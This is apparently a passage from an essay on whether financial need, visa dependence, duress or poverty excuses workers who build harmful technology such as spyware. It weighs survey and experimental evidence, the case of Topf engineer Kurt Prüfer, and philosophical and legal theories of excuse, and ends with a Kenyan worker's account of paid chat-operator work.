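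In their written answers, Canadians were much more likely than Americans to say they were desperate for any job, at a time when unemployment among young Canadians had reached 14.5%. Americans more often mentioned pay and career progress. One said that applying to a certain company depended on "how much they are willing to buy my morals from me". The researchers warn that the sample is small and unrepresentative and that comparisons between groups are only exploratory. Among the final-year students and recent graduates, 61 were in Canada and 29 in the United States.

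Respondents' reasons also varied with the wrong in question. Many of those worried about exploitative working conditions said they couldn't find work if they ruled out every company involved. Many of those worried about privacy said the prestige, salary and opportunities mattered more to them. Those worried about harm to mental health tended to say that users, lawmakers or society were responsible. These were partly different people, so there is no evidence that any one student changed reasons from one wrong to another. But the job market was equally bad in every case, which suggests that some students chose a reason to fit the wrong they were asked about.

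*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 of them about ethical concerns they had had at work. Some respondents said their families, high prices or dependence on the job made it harder to act on these concerns. Others could act because they had savings, few debts or parents who would take them in. One interviewee no longer needed his pay cheque because he had received life insurance money after his father died. These stories are decent evidence that need holds people back, since some people acted when they had something to fall back on.

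But an interviewee who had worked for a payday lender described how need can turn into an excuse. He said that people with dependents or a medical condition give their ethics less weight, until "you kind of are able to talk yourself into" having no choice. He also said that Indians on H-1B visas end up taking whatever job is available when they have to find work quickly. Another interviewee, asked what had made it harder to turn down a job, said "Just the big bag of money." Widder and colleagues recruited volunteers who already had ethical concerns, partly through social media and programming sites, so their interviews can't show how common these motives are. People may also remember their motives as better than they were.

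Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, surveyed a larger group, 421 software developers in Silicon Valley and the wider Bay Area, by smartphone in mid-2024. They asked the developers what they would do if they felt pressure at work to restrict people's freedoms, for instance by building a security feature that could be used to surveil citizens. Of those who answered, 74% said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue.

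The 74% figure is easy to misuse because the question was hypothetical, the sample was not representative, and a feature that *could* help with surveillance is milder than one designed for it. The researchers suggest that people might comply because of job pressure, a sense of duty or a belief that someone else would do it, but they didn't measure which of these reasons applied. Developers in social media and advertising were the most willing to build such features, while those in enterprise software and education were more likely to say they would resist. Nothing in the survey shows that the social media developers were poorer.

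Andrew Duca, the tax software founder who told IT Brew that developers are now more afraid of losing their jobs, thinks most developers stay quiet less out of fear than because of "golden handcuffs", or pay too good to give up. "You're gonna turn your head to a lot of things," he said of developers who earn seven figures. This is one employer's impression, and few developers earn that much.

### Experiments on money and dishonesty

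Experiments, unlike surveys, can vary how much money people have or stand to gain. Schneider, Brun and Weber found that immoral work pays more and attracts people who mind it less. If a harmful job pays $150,000 and a similar harmless one pays $130,000, a worker who could have had either took the harmful job for the extra $20,000, so needing the other $130,000 doesn't explain the choice.

Other researchers have tested whether being short of money makes people cheat. Billur Aksoy and Marco Palma (2019), in *The Effects of Scarcity on Cheating and In-Group Favoritism*, studied coffee farmers in Guatemala before the harvest, when money was tight, and again after it. The farmers could lie about a die roll to earn more. They cheated a good deal for their own benefit both times, and not noticeably more when they were poorer. *Does Poverty Negate the Impact of Social Norms on Cheating?* by Suparee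 Boonmanunt, Agne Kajackaite and Stephan Meier (2020) reports something similar among rice farmers in Thailand, but reminding those farmers of a norm against cheating made them more honest only after the harvest.

So a shortage of money didn't make these farmers more dishonest, though it may have made an appeal to their conscience less effective. The stakes were small, and cheating researchers is very different from helping a ministry find a journalist's sources. But the results are still evidence against the idea that need simply overrides people's morals.

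### Kurt Prüfer's bonus

Workers usually explain their motives after someone has accused them, but in Kurt Prüfer's case, documents from the time of his work also survive. Prüfer designed crematorium ovens for Auschwitz as an engineer at J. A. Topf and Sons, a company in Erfurt, Germany. The company mainly made malting equipment and boilers, but it also built crematorium ovens and supplied them to the SS for concentration camps during the Second World War.

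Soviet investigators arrested Prüfer in 1946. According to interrogation records that the historian Gerald Fleming published in 1993, he said he had known since the spring of 1943 that the SS was murdering people in gas chambers there and burning their bodies in the ovens. Asked why he had carried on, he said that he had a contract with Topf, that the work was important to the Nazi state, and that the Gestapo would have killed him if he had refused.

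If that was true, he was under a far worse threat than any other engineer in this report. But in November 1942 he had written to the company's owners to ask for a bonus, pointing out that he had designed the new three- and eight-chamber ovens mostly in his free time. His colleague Fritz Sander designed a still larger oven that year, apparently unasked, and later told the investigators that he had considered it his duty to help Germany win the war.

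Historians who have studied the company's papers, including Annegret Schüle, who led the memorial museum in its old offices, have found no evidence that the SS forced Topf or its engineers to do this work. The ovens made up only a few per cent of the company's sales, so the company could have survived without them.

The evidence has gaps. Prüfer was a prisoner when he said he had been afraid, and he had good reason to say so. A person in a police state can also fear refusing without having been threatened. And he wrote his letter before the spring of 1943, when by his own account he learned about the gas chambers, though the scale of the ovens gave him good reason to ask questions sooner. He may have become afraid later, but fear doesn't explain why he gave up his evenings to improve the ovens and then asked for extra money.

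### Telling need from rationalization

Few workers leave a letter like Prüfer's, but what they did is usually better evidence than how they explain it. Someone judging a worker, or judging themselves, can look for several signs:

- They looked for other work. Applications sent before anyone criticised them are better evidence of need than a statement that nobody was hiring.
- They asked to do something else. Rob Howard, who runs an AI education company, told IT Brew that many organisations will reassign someone who objects to a project. A worker who never asked may have been too frightened to, but should be able to say what they were frightened of.
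- They did what the job required and no more. Prüfer's free evenings count heavily against him. This sign can mislead, because someone terrified of dismissal may also work late to seem indispensable.
- Their needs stayed roughly the same as their pay rose. A worker who needed $60,000 when they joined and "needs" $200,000 five years later has probably been buying things.
- They behaved differently once the pressure eased. If someone blamed their visa and is still designing spyware three years after getting a green card, the visa was at most part of the reason.
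- They give the same reason whoever is asking. "I had no choice" to a critic and "it was too good to turn down" to a friend can't both be the whole truth.

Most workers will have mixed motives, and it is unfair to dismiss a real need because the worker also enjoyed the salary. It helps to ask whether need alone would have kept the worker in the job. The H-1B engineer takes home $9,000 a month, and her family spends $6,500. If a harmless company would have sponsored her at a take-home pay of $7,500, she could have covered those costs there, so need doesn't explain why she stayed. If the only harmless job open to her had paid $4,000, need explains her choice well, even if she was also hoping for a promotion.

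## Whether the pressure excuses the work

Suppose the H-1B engineer with a husband and a four-year-old gives in out of need and spends three months extending the spyware to another messaging app, knowing that the ministry will use it on journalists. She has no other job offer, and if she refuses, there is a 30% chance that her family will have to go back to a poor but safe country. Her work on the spyware is wrong, so she needs an excuse, and the main theories of duress disagree about whether she has one.

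### A fair opportunity to refuse

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) that the law should punish only people who had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey it. Hart was mainly concerned with punishment, but David Brink and Dana Nelkin applied the idea to moral blame in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* (2013). As Agule explains in *Distinctive Duress*, they think people are responsible only if they can recognise moral reasons and act on them, and have a fair opportunity to do so. Someone with a gun to their head may still reason well but lacks that opportunity.

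The argument for excusing people under pressure is that blame is a burden, and it is unfair to put it on someone who had no decent way of avoiding it. Brink and Nelkin say that giving in to a threat is justified if the threatened evil is worse than the wrong. A person therefore needs an excuse only when the threatened evil is less bad than the wrong but still too much to ask them to face.

The engineer's abilities are unimpaired, so her excuse depends on her opportunity to avoid the work. She had a poor one, because she could probably have stayed in the country and could have looked for another sponsor first. On this view, she has a fairly good partial excuse for the first few weeks and a weaker one for each month she sends no applications. If returning home would mean prison for her husband because of his politics, she might have a full excuse.

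The theory depends heavily on the word "fair", which is a problem because two people can agree about every fact of her situation and still disagree about whether a 30% risk is too much to ask. To settle that, they would have to consider what happens to the journalists, which isn't a fact about her opportunity. The theory also seems too lenient toward a colleague who faces the same threat but enjoys the work and would have done it anyway, because his opportunity to refuse was as poor as hers.

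### What the worker intended

Sliwa's theory easily accounts for that colleague. In *The Power of Excuses*, she argues that when people do wrong, we can normally infer that they lacked a morally adequate intention at that moment. She uses "intention" to mean a plan that guides what someone is doing now, which is more than a wish or a good general character. An excuse blocks the inference by tracing the wrong to something else, such as ignorance or a loss of self-control. The witness who gave false testimony under police pressure may have intended to tell the truth until she broke down.

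Someone who gives in changes their intention, while someone who breaks down keeps it but can no longer act on it. Sliwa borrows the philosopher J. L. Austin's example of taking two portions of ice cream at a college dinner when there is only one for each guest. He gives in to temptation, but he doesn't snatch or gobble, so he hasn't lost control. She also cites a test for loss of control from Richard Holton and Stephen Shute. A killer who puts on gloves before picking up the hammer still cares about getting caught, which suggests that he is in control. The same would be true of a programmer who takes care to keep her name off the spyware's code.

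This makes the engineer harder to excuse. Panic might excuse her for saying yes in her manager's office, but it can hardly explain three months of designing and testing. Sliwa accepts this kind of result. She says that if someone threatens to hurt your child unless you steal a wallet, and you calmly weigh the risks and steal it, the threat gives you no excuse, though it may well justify the theft.

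That answer is easy to accept for a stolen wallet, but the engineer has no justification for her work. Another engineer might face the same threat and spend the first week too terrified to think straight. On Sliwa's account, he may have an excuse for that week's work, while the first engineer has none for hers. Yet she may have stayed calm for her child's sake, and it seems odd to blame her more for that. The size of the threat ought to count for something, whether or not she can still think straight.

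People seem to care about what a person under pressure wanted. Robert Woolfolk, John Doris and John Darley tested this in three experiments, reported in *Identification, Situational Constraint, and Social Cognition* (2006). Participants read about Bill, who has learned that his wife is having an affair with his friend Frank. Hijackers seize the plane both men are on and threaten to kill them and other passengers unless Bill shoots Frank. In one version Bill is horrified but obeys, and in another he wants Frank dead and is glad to obey. The researchers also varied how much choice Bill had. In the most extreme version, the hijackers give him a drug that makes him unable to disobey.

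Participants held the willing Bill more responsible than the reluctant one, even when he could have done nothing else. A fictional murder on a plane is very different from office work, and popular judgments can be mistaken. But the result suggests that it is natural for critics to ask whether an engineer would have built the tool without the threat. Reluctance makes her less blameworthy than an eager colleague, but it doesn't show how much blame she deserves for going ahead.

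### Compassion and unfair burdens

Kelly argues in *What Is an Excuse?* that we should judge acts and people by different standards. An act is wrong if nobody could justify it to the people it hurts, however hard it was for the wrongdoer to do better. Whether the person deserves blame depends on how much we can reasonably expect of someone facing the same obstacles. For Kelly, an excuse doesn't require a breakdown, or even good will. Stealing is wrong whether the thief wants to treat a sick child or buy video games, but the desperate parent deserves less blame.

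Kelly's reason for leniency is that morality unfairly demands far more of some people than of others, through no fault of their own. Compassion is an appropriate response to that unfairness, but it isn't a duty, and she is especially unwilling to demand it of the victims. She avoids saying that people with an excuse *couldn't* have acted better, because nobody can reliably tell an ability that someone failed to use from one they never had, and trying to might lead us to excuse everyone. She also warns people not to hold others to a standard higher than one "we ourselves could confidently meet".

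The engineer's excuse is strongest under this theory. A colleague with citizenship could refuse to build the same feature and risk only some months of pay, while she risks her family having to leave the country. Few of her critics could say with confidence that they would take that risk. She therefore has a substantial excuse, whether she was distressed or calm when she made her decision.

But what most people would do can't be the test, because most people may behave badly. In Falk and colleagues' mouse experiment, most of the people who decided in groups took the money, but nobody would say that makes €10 an excuse. Kelly sometimes writes of obstacles that would lead most people astray, and sometimes of burdens that we can morally expect people to bear. The second wording is safer, but it leaves open how heavy a burden has to be to excuse someone, which was also the difficulty with fair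 opportunity.

### Abra's place in the queue

Craig Agule thinks people sometimes do wrong because of something good about them. Everyone has limited attention, and good parents give a lot of theirs to their own children. They notice a child's need sooner than a stranger would, and it moves them more. This makes them worse at noticing what other people need. Agule calls the resulting mistakes "cases in the shadows".

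In one of his examples, Abra lives with her children in a country that is fairly peaceful but offers them few prospects. She could wait in a long queue to emigrate, or jump to the front by submitting fraudulent visa papers. She spends several weeks listing the pros and cons, then commits the fraud. Her children flourish in the new country, while other families who needed the move just as much wait longer.

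Agule doesn't think Abra's fraud was justified. Even if her own children should matter more to her than other people's, they don't matter infinitely more, and there are many families in the queue. She also has no ordinary excuse, because her mind was working well. He thinks excusing her that way would even be insulting, since it would imply that her action as a mother wasn't really hers. He instead defends her on the grounds of what he calls distinctive duress. Her fraud came from the kind of concern we want parents to have, and because of that concern we can't reasonably expect her to have given the other families their due.

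This defence can apply even if no one has threatened the person, so it could cover pressure from a visa rule. The engineer could use it if worry about her child had stopped her from thinking about the journalists. That is hard to believe of someone whose whole task is to copy people's messages, but easier to believe of the login service's maintainer, who may go for weeks without any reminder of the ministry.

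Abra's own case shows how broadly the defence could apply. A parent who grabs her child from a burning room may not see the other children there, but Abra had weeks to think and wrote a list. If the other families were never on it, she seems to have left them off. Agule allows that she may have seen their claims and failed to act on them, but then her attention is less clearly the problem. He admits that people will always argue about which cases qualify, and that few may do so.

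### Dudley's two employees

On these theories, a person can do wrong and deserve no blame at all. In *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing*, Bruno (2022) doubts that this ever happens. He imagines that mobsters threaten to beat up a grocer, Dudley, unless he fires an employee and hires one of their relatives. Dudley fires Ralph, an excellent worker whose family will suffer badly. The usual view is that Dudley acted wrongly but the threat excuses him.

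Bruno then adds another employee to the example. Ollie is a mediocre worker from a fairly wealthy family, though he doesn't deserve to lose his job either. If Dudley fires Ollie instead, most people would probably say Dudley does nothing wrong. Yet firing Ollie would have been wrong without the mobsters' threat. The threat has therefore changed what Dudley is permitted to do, which is what a justification is supposed to do.

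Defenders of the usual view can reply that a threat may justify some acts and excuse others. Bruno illustrates this reply with arbitrary numbers. Suppose the reasons against firing Ralph weigh 40, the reasons against firing Ollie weigh 20, and the threat weighs 30. Suppose also that duress fully excuses a wrong if the reasons against it outweigh the threat by no more than 15.

Firing Ollie: 30 − 20 = +10, so it is justified.

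Firing Ralph: 30 − 40 = −10, so it is wrong but fully excused.

If the mobsters had told Dudley to kill Ralph, the result would be far below −15, and he would be to blame. Bruno objects that this leaves full excuses for only a narrow range of cases. In those cases, we could just as well say that Dudley is slightly to blame and that the rest of us should go easy on him. Bruno accepts partial excuses and thinks most excuses in real life are partial.

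On Bruno's argument, it matters whether the engineer could have done a lesser wrong instead. Suppose her manager would have let her spend those months maintaining the login service. That would have helped the spyware a little, but like firing Ollie, it might have been permissible under such a threat. Extending the spyware was not permissible, so on his view the threat can reduce her blame but not remove it.

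Bruno's view is harder to accept from the victims' perspective. Imagine someone holds a worker's child at gunpoint until she copies a journalist's messages, and the journalist goes to prison. If she is wholly blameless, Bruno must say she did nothing wrong, whereas Kelly would say she still wronged the journalist. Bruno might answer that an act can be right overall and still wrong somebody. Kelly discusses such a case from Thomas Nagel, in which someone twists an innocent child's arm for an urgent purpose. The disagreement matters a good deal in the gunpoint case but much less for someone who risks losing a job and a visa, because on either view she will nearly always have at most a partial excuse.

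### Mary and the gunmen

In *Individual Responsibility under Systemic Corruption*, Ceva and Bagnoli (2021) argue that pressure excuses little. Like Aristotle, they distinguish threats from physical force. A threat works only if you consider it and decide to comply, so you act for reasons and the action is still yours.

They test this with the case of Mary, who has finished her shift at a newspaper and is leaving with her baby daughter when gunmen threaten to kill the baby unless Mary lets them into the building. She does, knowing that they will probably murder some of her colleagues.

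Ceva and Bagnoli say that Mary did choose, and that terror didn't paralyse her. Letting her daughter die was "unthinkable" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning that she couldn't treat it as an option because of what she loved most. A decision that comes so directly from what a person cares about belongs to that person more than most decisions do. They therefore hold Mary fully responsible, and think it would be appropriate for her to feel guilty. But they don't blame her. They think compassion is a better response, because everything she could have done was wrong.

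They do blame Professor Desert, who has moved to the imaginary country of Favoria and sits on a committee that awards research money. The committee is supposed to fund the best work, but its members have long traded favours. Desert supports an original proposal from Dr Excel, who is early in his career and can't continue his research without the grant. The chair prefers a rehash by Professor Golucky, who once helped the chair's junior colleague get a senior post. Other members phone Desert and hint that she will lose her place on the committee unless she backs the chair. Desert, who has devoted her whole life to becoming a professor in Favoria and given up having a family to do it, votes for Golucky.

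Ceva and Bagnoli argue that Desert and Mary reason in the same way, since each does something she would otherwise refuse to do to protect what she cares about most. They distinguish the two cases by the capacity in which each woman acts. The gunmen threaten Mary as a mother and may not know that she works there, whereas Desert's colleagues threaten her as a committee member to get her vote. The research council gave her that vote to choose the best work, and fear for her status doesn't justify using it to protect her career instead. Using it that way also wrongs Excel, who was entitled to have the committee judge his work on its merits.

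They limit this conclusion to public institutions that are legitimate or nearly just, even if corruption has spread through part of them. The blame is also only *pro tanto*, so other considerations, such as the risk of retaliation against Desert's colleagues, might outweigh it. They think pity is appropriate when refusing would bring severe and immediate hardship and the institution doesn't protect those who refuse. They also say that people who make great sacrifices to resist deserve praise, even though resisting is only their duty.

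The argument about responsibility is convincing, but the two women also face very different threats. Desert stands to lose a committee seat and some prestige, and it is a stretch to call that unthinkable in the way a daughter's death is. If the chair had threatened to kill Desert's child, few people would blame her for voting for Golucky, although she would still be misusing her office. So the size of the threat seems to explain a good part of the difference in our reactions, and her office explains only some of it.

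### From public office to private employment

The first half of the argument applies to everyone. The engineer weighed her options and chose to build the feature, so, like Aristotle's captain in the storm, she did have a choice. The second half is harder to apply to her, because Desert betrays the purpose for which she holds her power, while the engineer does exactly what her employer hired her to do. If the terms of a job determined blame, she would be blameless, and a colleague who secretly sabotaged the spyware would be at fault.

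Her fault must have another source, most obviously the duty not to help violate people's rights, which she owes the journalists whatever her contract says. Breaching that duty is enough to make the work wrong, but it doesn't involve the betrayal of trust that makes Desert's vote worse than an ordinary favour to a friend.

Some private employees do hold power in trust for other people, such as a security reviewer who can block a release or a privacy officer whose job is to protect users. If the reviewer approves the spyware to keep a visa, the case is much closer to Desert's. The same is true of a ministry official who signs off the list of journalists to avoid losing a promotion, at least if the ministry is otherwise legitimate. Ceva and Bagnoli leave considerable room for pity for an ordinary engineer who stands to lose her family's life in the country and whom nobody will protect if she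 refuses.

Workers may sincerely feel that what they do under orders isn't their own action. Emilie Caspar, Julia Christensen and colleagues studied this in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016). Pairs of women took turns harming each other. Depending on the group, pressing a key either took a small sum of money from the other woman or gave her a painful electric shock, and the woman who pressed it earned about five pence. Sometimes she chose freely whether to do it, and at other times an experimenter stood beside her and told her what to do.

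Each press also produced a tone 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later, and the participant estimated the delay. People usually perceive the delay between an action and its result as shorter when they act voluntarily than when something else moves their hand. Participants judged the delay longer when obeying an order than when choosing freely. In a second experiment, their brain activity showed a weaker response to the tone under orders. The researchers concluded that obeying an order can feel closer to a passive movement than to a fully voluntary action.

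These participants faced no threat comparable to deportation, and their judgments of a delay of less than a second are only an indirect measure of how responsible they felt. They also pressed the key on purpose. So the study gives some reason to believe workers who say they felt like a tool, but no reason to think they weren't responsible for what they did. An engineer who takes orders all day should perhaps be a little less sure that her work is acceptable just because she doesn't feel guilty about it.

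### Weighing the cost against the harm

Most of these theories need a way to compare what the worker would have lost with what the victims suffered, such as a proportionality test. Under this test, pressure excuses more when the worker would lose more by refusing, and less when the harm to the victims is greater. The test counts the harm that a reasonable person in the job would have expected. Nobody can measure the worker's loss and the victims' harm on a single scale, but the test still rules out some pleas, such as citing the loss of a bonus to excuse helping a ministry jail people. A real threat to a child's life, however, could excuse building almost any software.

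It is easy to apply the test unevenly when the harm is uncertain. A frightened worker tends to treat her own risk as if it will happen and the victims' risk as if it won't. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an engineer's refusal would spare 40 phones a year on average. If one infected phone in 50 leads to an arrest, her refusal spares

40 × 1/50 = 0.8 arrests.

Against that, she has a 0.3 chance of having to take her family back to a safe country. Prison is usually much worse than that, and here it is also more likely. On these invented figures, the pressure reduces her blame but comes nowhere near removing it. If only one phone in 5,000 led to an arrest, the figure would be 0.008 and she would have a much better excuse, though the spying would still wrong the people whose messages it copied.

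Harms that are tiny for each victim raise a different problem. Suppose a sponsored worker builds a checkout page that tricks two million people into paying $3 each. No customer loses anything close to what the worker would lose by leaving the country, so the excuse looks very strong if we compare people one at a time. But the losses add up to $6 million, and the excuse looks very weak against that total. Neither method is satisfactory on its own, because the first would excuse any fraud that spread its losses thinly enough, and the second would let enough $3 losses outweigh a child's life.

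It helps to look for the people a small loss hurts badly. If the $3 charge pushes one customer in a thousand into a $35 overdraft fee, that is 2,000 people, some of whom were already short of food money. They have a much stronger complaint than the average customer. The total shouldn't be the only number, though it still matters because it shows how much wrong the page does.

The duress in philosophers' examples usually lasts a few minutes, while a worker waiting for a green card may be under pressure for ten years. Long pressure wears people down, and Kelly and Sliwa would both take that exhaustion seriously. A family also becomes more settled over time, so leaving may be harder in the fifth year than in the first. But the engineer has evenings and weekends to look for a new sponsor, whereas Mary had no time to find another way out.

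The harm also keeps growing. If her work helps infect 100 phones a year, the total is 300 after three years, while leaving would still uproot her family only once. An excuse that was fairly good in the first month gets weaker if she does nothing to end the situation. Someone who has applied to 60 companies without success has a much better excuse, because she has looked for a way out and not found one.

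### Walking into the trap

Critics sometimes say that visa holders knew the terms when they came, so they can't use them as an excuse now. Kelly considers a general version of this objection, that we feel less sympathy for someone who gambled away his wages than for someone whose troubles aren't of his own making. She replies that we should ask whether the person ought to have avoided the situation and could have done so without too great a burden. If they had a fair opportunity to avoid it, they may be to blame now, even though most people would falter under the same pressure. Sliwa makes a similar point about self-control, which people can lose through negligence, such as by drinking too much or picking a fight.

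Moving abroad for a job wrongs nobody, and neither does accepting a visa that depends on one employer. An engineer who came to work on backup software did nothing she ought to have avoided, even if she knew that losing her job would leave her only 60 days to find a new sponsor. If the company later moves her to spyware, her excuse is as good as if she had never known about the deadline.

The case is different if she also knew about the spyware when she accepted the job from abroad, and refusing would have meant only staying where she was. She could foresee that leaving would become much harder once she had moved her family, so she can't fully rely on that difficulty as an excuse now. But she still has some excuse, because the threat to her child is just as real and the child had no say. It seems fairest to blame her for taking the job and to give the later pressure less weight than usual,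 but still some.

Workers can also make themselves more dependent after they arrive. If the engineer learned about the ministry in January and turned down a harmless sponsor in March because it paid $1,000 a month less, she chose to stay exposed to the threat she cites in June. Her family could have lived on the lower wage. A large mortgage taken out after January would also count against her, though less, because buying a house is ordinary and wouldn't have reduced her time to find a sponsor.

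The person may have made the earlier choice under pressure too, in which case Kelly's question also applies to that choice. Someone who took the spyware job to get a child out of a war zone knew what the work was, but had no fair opportunity to turn it down. For people born into severe poverty or injustice, we might look back a long way without finding a choice much freer than the present one.

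## Poverty, unjust circumstances and forced labour

The H-1B engineer fears one event, a dismissal that could send her family home. Someone who has been poor since childhood may have no such event to fear. Nobody is threatening them, and turning down a harmful job would leave them about as poor as they already are, but that poverty may itself be hard to bear. Criminal lawyers have argued for half a century about whether this kind of pressure can excuse a person, and most of their arguments also apply to harmful work.

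### The "rotten social background" defence

*Rotten Social Background* (Delgado, 1985) recounts *United States v. Alexander*, the case that started the argument over whether severe deprivation can excuse a crime. A young man shot and killed a marine in a tavern after the marine called him a racist name. He had grown up poor in Watts, California, and his father had deserted the family. A psychiatrist testified that this "rotten social background" had impaired his control over his behaviour, but declined to call him insane. The trial judge told the jurors to ignore the background and consider only whether he was legally insane. They found him sane, and he received a sentence of twenty years to life. An appeals court upheld the result in 1973. Judge David Bazelon dissented in part because he thought the testimony might have persuaded the jury to acquit.

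Bazelon later set two conditions for punishing anyone. The person's mental, emotional and behavioural controls must have been intact, and society's conduct towards that person must entitle it to condemn them. He thought it unjust to put people in dehumanising conditions, do nothing to improve those conditions, and then order those people to "Behave—or else!" Because the second condition depends on how society has acted, it could fail even if the defendant's self-control was intact.

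Delgado, who wanted courts to take such a defence seriously, also describes a social contract argument. People owe obedience to the law in return for the benefits of living under it, so those who get few of the benefits owe less obedience.

The legal scholar Stephen Morse replied that every environment makes some choices easy and others hard, and that poverty rarely removes the power to choose. Some poor people obey the law, some rich people break it, and crime often rises when the economy improves. In *Severe Environmental Deprivation (aka RSB)* (2011), Morse calls such deprivation a tragedy but says it should not be a defence by itself.

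Courts and legislatures have sided with Morse. None has ever recognised the defence, according to Lambert's *A Way Out of the "Rotten Social Background" Stalemate*. Delgado himself wrote in 2011 that the United States was unlikely to adopt it any time soon, as Gilman (2013) notes. But that history is weaker evidence about everyday blame, because a court that acquits a dangerous person has to release them or find another reason to hold them. Bazelon never solved that problem, but someone deciding how much to blame a data worker doesn't face it.

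Even Morse, as Lambert explains, would partially excuse anyone whose rationality was impaired or who faced a hard choice, though he insists that poverty counts only if it made the person less rational at the time. Robinson, in *Are We Responsible for Who We Are?*, is a little more lenient. He thinks deprivation alone is not enough, but that it might excuse someone whose experience had forced on them beliefs and values that nobody could reasonably expect them to resist.

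### Hardship that lasts for years

In *Situating guilt*, the legal scholar Federica Coppola (2025) proposes a partial excuse that doesn't require a defect in the person's reasoning. The person must have lived with serious hardship for a long time and still be living with it. Help from the state or other people must have been missing or inadequate. The hardship must also have limited the person's choices in a way that contributed to the offence. Someone who met all these tests would still have committed a crime, but would be less guilty of it and would automatically get a lighter sentence.

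In an ordinary case of duress, a person must either commit a crime or very soon suffer serious harm. The defendant Coppola describes is already suffering the harm and commits the crime to cope with it. Coppola argues that years of stress are not different in kind from sudden fear, and that people in both situations may have nobody to turn to.

One of her examples is an 18-year-old who lives in an abusive home in a violent neighbourhood, sells drugs for money and carries a gun for protection. He probably qualifies. An unemployed man who beats his wife does not, because hitting her does not help him survive or cope with unemployment.

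Coppola lists disadvantage based on immigration status among the relevant hardships, but the H-1B engineer would struggle to qualify. She is well paid, and her plea is about what might happen to her family, so ordinary duress suits it better. A data worker who earns a few dollars a day comes much closer to qualifying.

Coppola's proposal is not law anywhere, but most scholars accept that disadvantage can justify a lighter sentence. The sentencing guidelines for England and Wales have listed a deprived background as a mitigating factor since April 2024, but the US federal guidelines of 2023 ruled out socio-economic status as a reason to depart from the usual range.

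How much poverty or injustice excuses a wrong depends on the kind of wrong. Coppola reports that the philosopher Tommie Shelby distinguishes duties of fair play from natural duties. Shoplifting and welfare fraud breach duties of fair play, which assume a fair society, so people whom society has treated very unfairly may have less reason to keep them. But everyone has a natural duty not to be cruel or cause gratuitous harm, however badly society has treated them. On Shelby's view, a poor childhood could hardly excuse someone who helps a ministry jail journalists. Cheating a pensioner online is harder to classify. David Brink, whom Coppola also cites, thinks fraud can sometimes be a rational response to a lack of opportunity, but the pensioner, like the journalists, didn't cause that lack.

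Yang (2025), in *Responsibility and the Social Dimension of Addiction*, argues that painful social conditions can themselves work like duress. The main example is Kathy, a 36-year-old woman in Atlanta who lived on sex work and a monthly welfare cheque of $253. Her estranged husband continued to abuse her. She was addicted to crack cocaine, severely neglected her six children, and told an interviewer that she kept smoking "to ease the pain".

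A plea of duress normally has to meet five conditions: the harm must be imminent, it must be severe, there must be no reasonable escape, the person must reasonably believe that the choice is real, and they must not be responsible for being in that position. Yang thinks Kathy, a mother who failed to cook for her children or bathe them, may well meet these conditions. Poverty and violence caused her severe distress, treatment was scarce where she lived, and much of her situation was not her doing. She therefore has at least a partial excuse for the neglect, though a weaker one if it seriously damaged her children's health.

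Yang says that poverty alone is not enough for an excuse, and that the excuse, like the H-1B engineer's, weakens as a person gets time to make other plans. It weakens more slowly for people who have trouble affording next week's bus fare. Yang defends the argument only for wrongs connected with addiction, and extending it to work takes some care because Kathy's drug dulled her distress directly, while a harmful job relieves distress only through its pay. A worker who offers this excuse therefore has to show that no available harmless job would have paid enough to relieve the same distress.

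### Whether such excuses demean poor people

Most poor people never defraud anyone, and excusing crime as a result of poverty seems disrespectful to them. Morse warns that such an excuse would mark poor people as "less than full moral agents". He also argues that punishing someone who freely broke the law respects them as a person, and that the victims of crime tend to be poor as well.

Coppola replies that her excuse is about people's options, not the quality of their minds. The 18-year-old reasons perfectly well about a bad set of choices. Yang adds that someone who loses psychological control may be less of a moral agent, which can justify other people making decisions for them. Bad circumstances reduce blame without having that effect. If a terrorist forces a mother at gunpoint to drive a getaway car, we excuse her without thinking any less of her judgment.

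The reply works less well for Lambert's own proposal, which relies on research by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir. They argue that urgent need overloads people's thinking, and Lambert hopes this will satisfy Morse's requirement of diminished rationality. This version of the excuse therefore has the best chance in court, but it is also the one poor people have most reason to resent.

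Most poor people don't take harmful work, which shows that they can usually refuse it, though not that refusing is as easy for them as for anyone else. Comparing a worker with people in similar circumstances still helps us judge that worker. If ten neighbours with similar rents and families turned down the same job, we should ask how they managed. Perhaps they had relatives who could lend them money and the worker did not.

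### Who is entitled to blame

Standing to blame is a particular person's or society's right to blame someone. Hypocrisy or a share in the guilt can undermine it. Bazelon's condition about society's own conduct is a claim about standing. Coppola reports that Nicola Lacey and others go further and argue that a state which caused such hardship, or failed to relieve it, lacks the moral authority to punish those who suffer it. The philosopher Jules Holroyd examines a similar argument by the legal theorist Antony Duff.

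Suppose a landlord triples a tenant's rent, then calls her a disgrace for taking a job in a fraudulent call centre to pay it. She can fairly reply that he is in no position to criticise her, but she can't say this to a pensioner she cheated, who had no part in raising the rent. The landlord has lost his standing to blame her, though she deserves the same amount of blame whoever criticises her. She has reason to blame herself even if nobody with standing ever finds out.

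A company that gives someone wrongful work has little standing to condemn them for doing it, whether or not the company caused their poverty. The spyware company could hardly condemn its engineer for the harm done to the journalists. An official who works to abolish the 60-day grace period is badly placed to criticise visa holders for not resigning. The journalists can still criticise the engineer, and so can a colleague who refused the work.

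A state's position is harder because it prosecutes partly on behalf of victims. If it stopped prosecuting fraud by people it had neglected, it would fail the people they defrauded, many of whom it may have neglected too. A state that has neglected offenders should probably still prosecute them for the victims' sake, but it ought to admit its own part and punish them less.

### Five cents a message

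Michael Geoffrey Asia (2025), in *The Emotional Labor Behind AI Intimacy*, describes being paid to tell strangers that he loved them. He had trained in Nairobi as an air cargo agent but applied for job after job in aviation without success. With young children to support, he went to work for Sama, an outsourcing company that labels data for AI developers. The pay didn't cover his basic needs, so he took a second job as a "text chat operator" at New Media Services.

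The advertisement referred to "interactive and creative communication". Applicants had to accept a non-disclosure agreement before going further. Asia says he learned only afterwards that he would be posing as invented people, typically using three to five profiles, in romantic and sexual conversations with users who didn't know who he was. His wife thought he was fixing servers. The company paid $0.05 for each message of a required length. He couldn't refuse or skip a conversation, and workers who missed their targets could lose assignments or their jobs. He was living in a single room in the Mathare slums, and his rent was weeks overdue.

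Asia writes that he was deceiving vulnerable people who wanted a real connection, which went against his faith, and that he felt guilty every night. But he says that "bills don't wait for convictions" and that he was already in the job.

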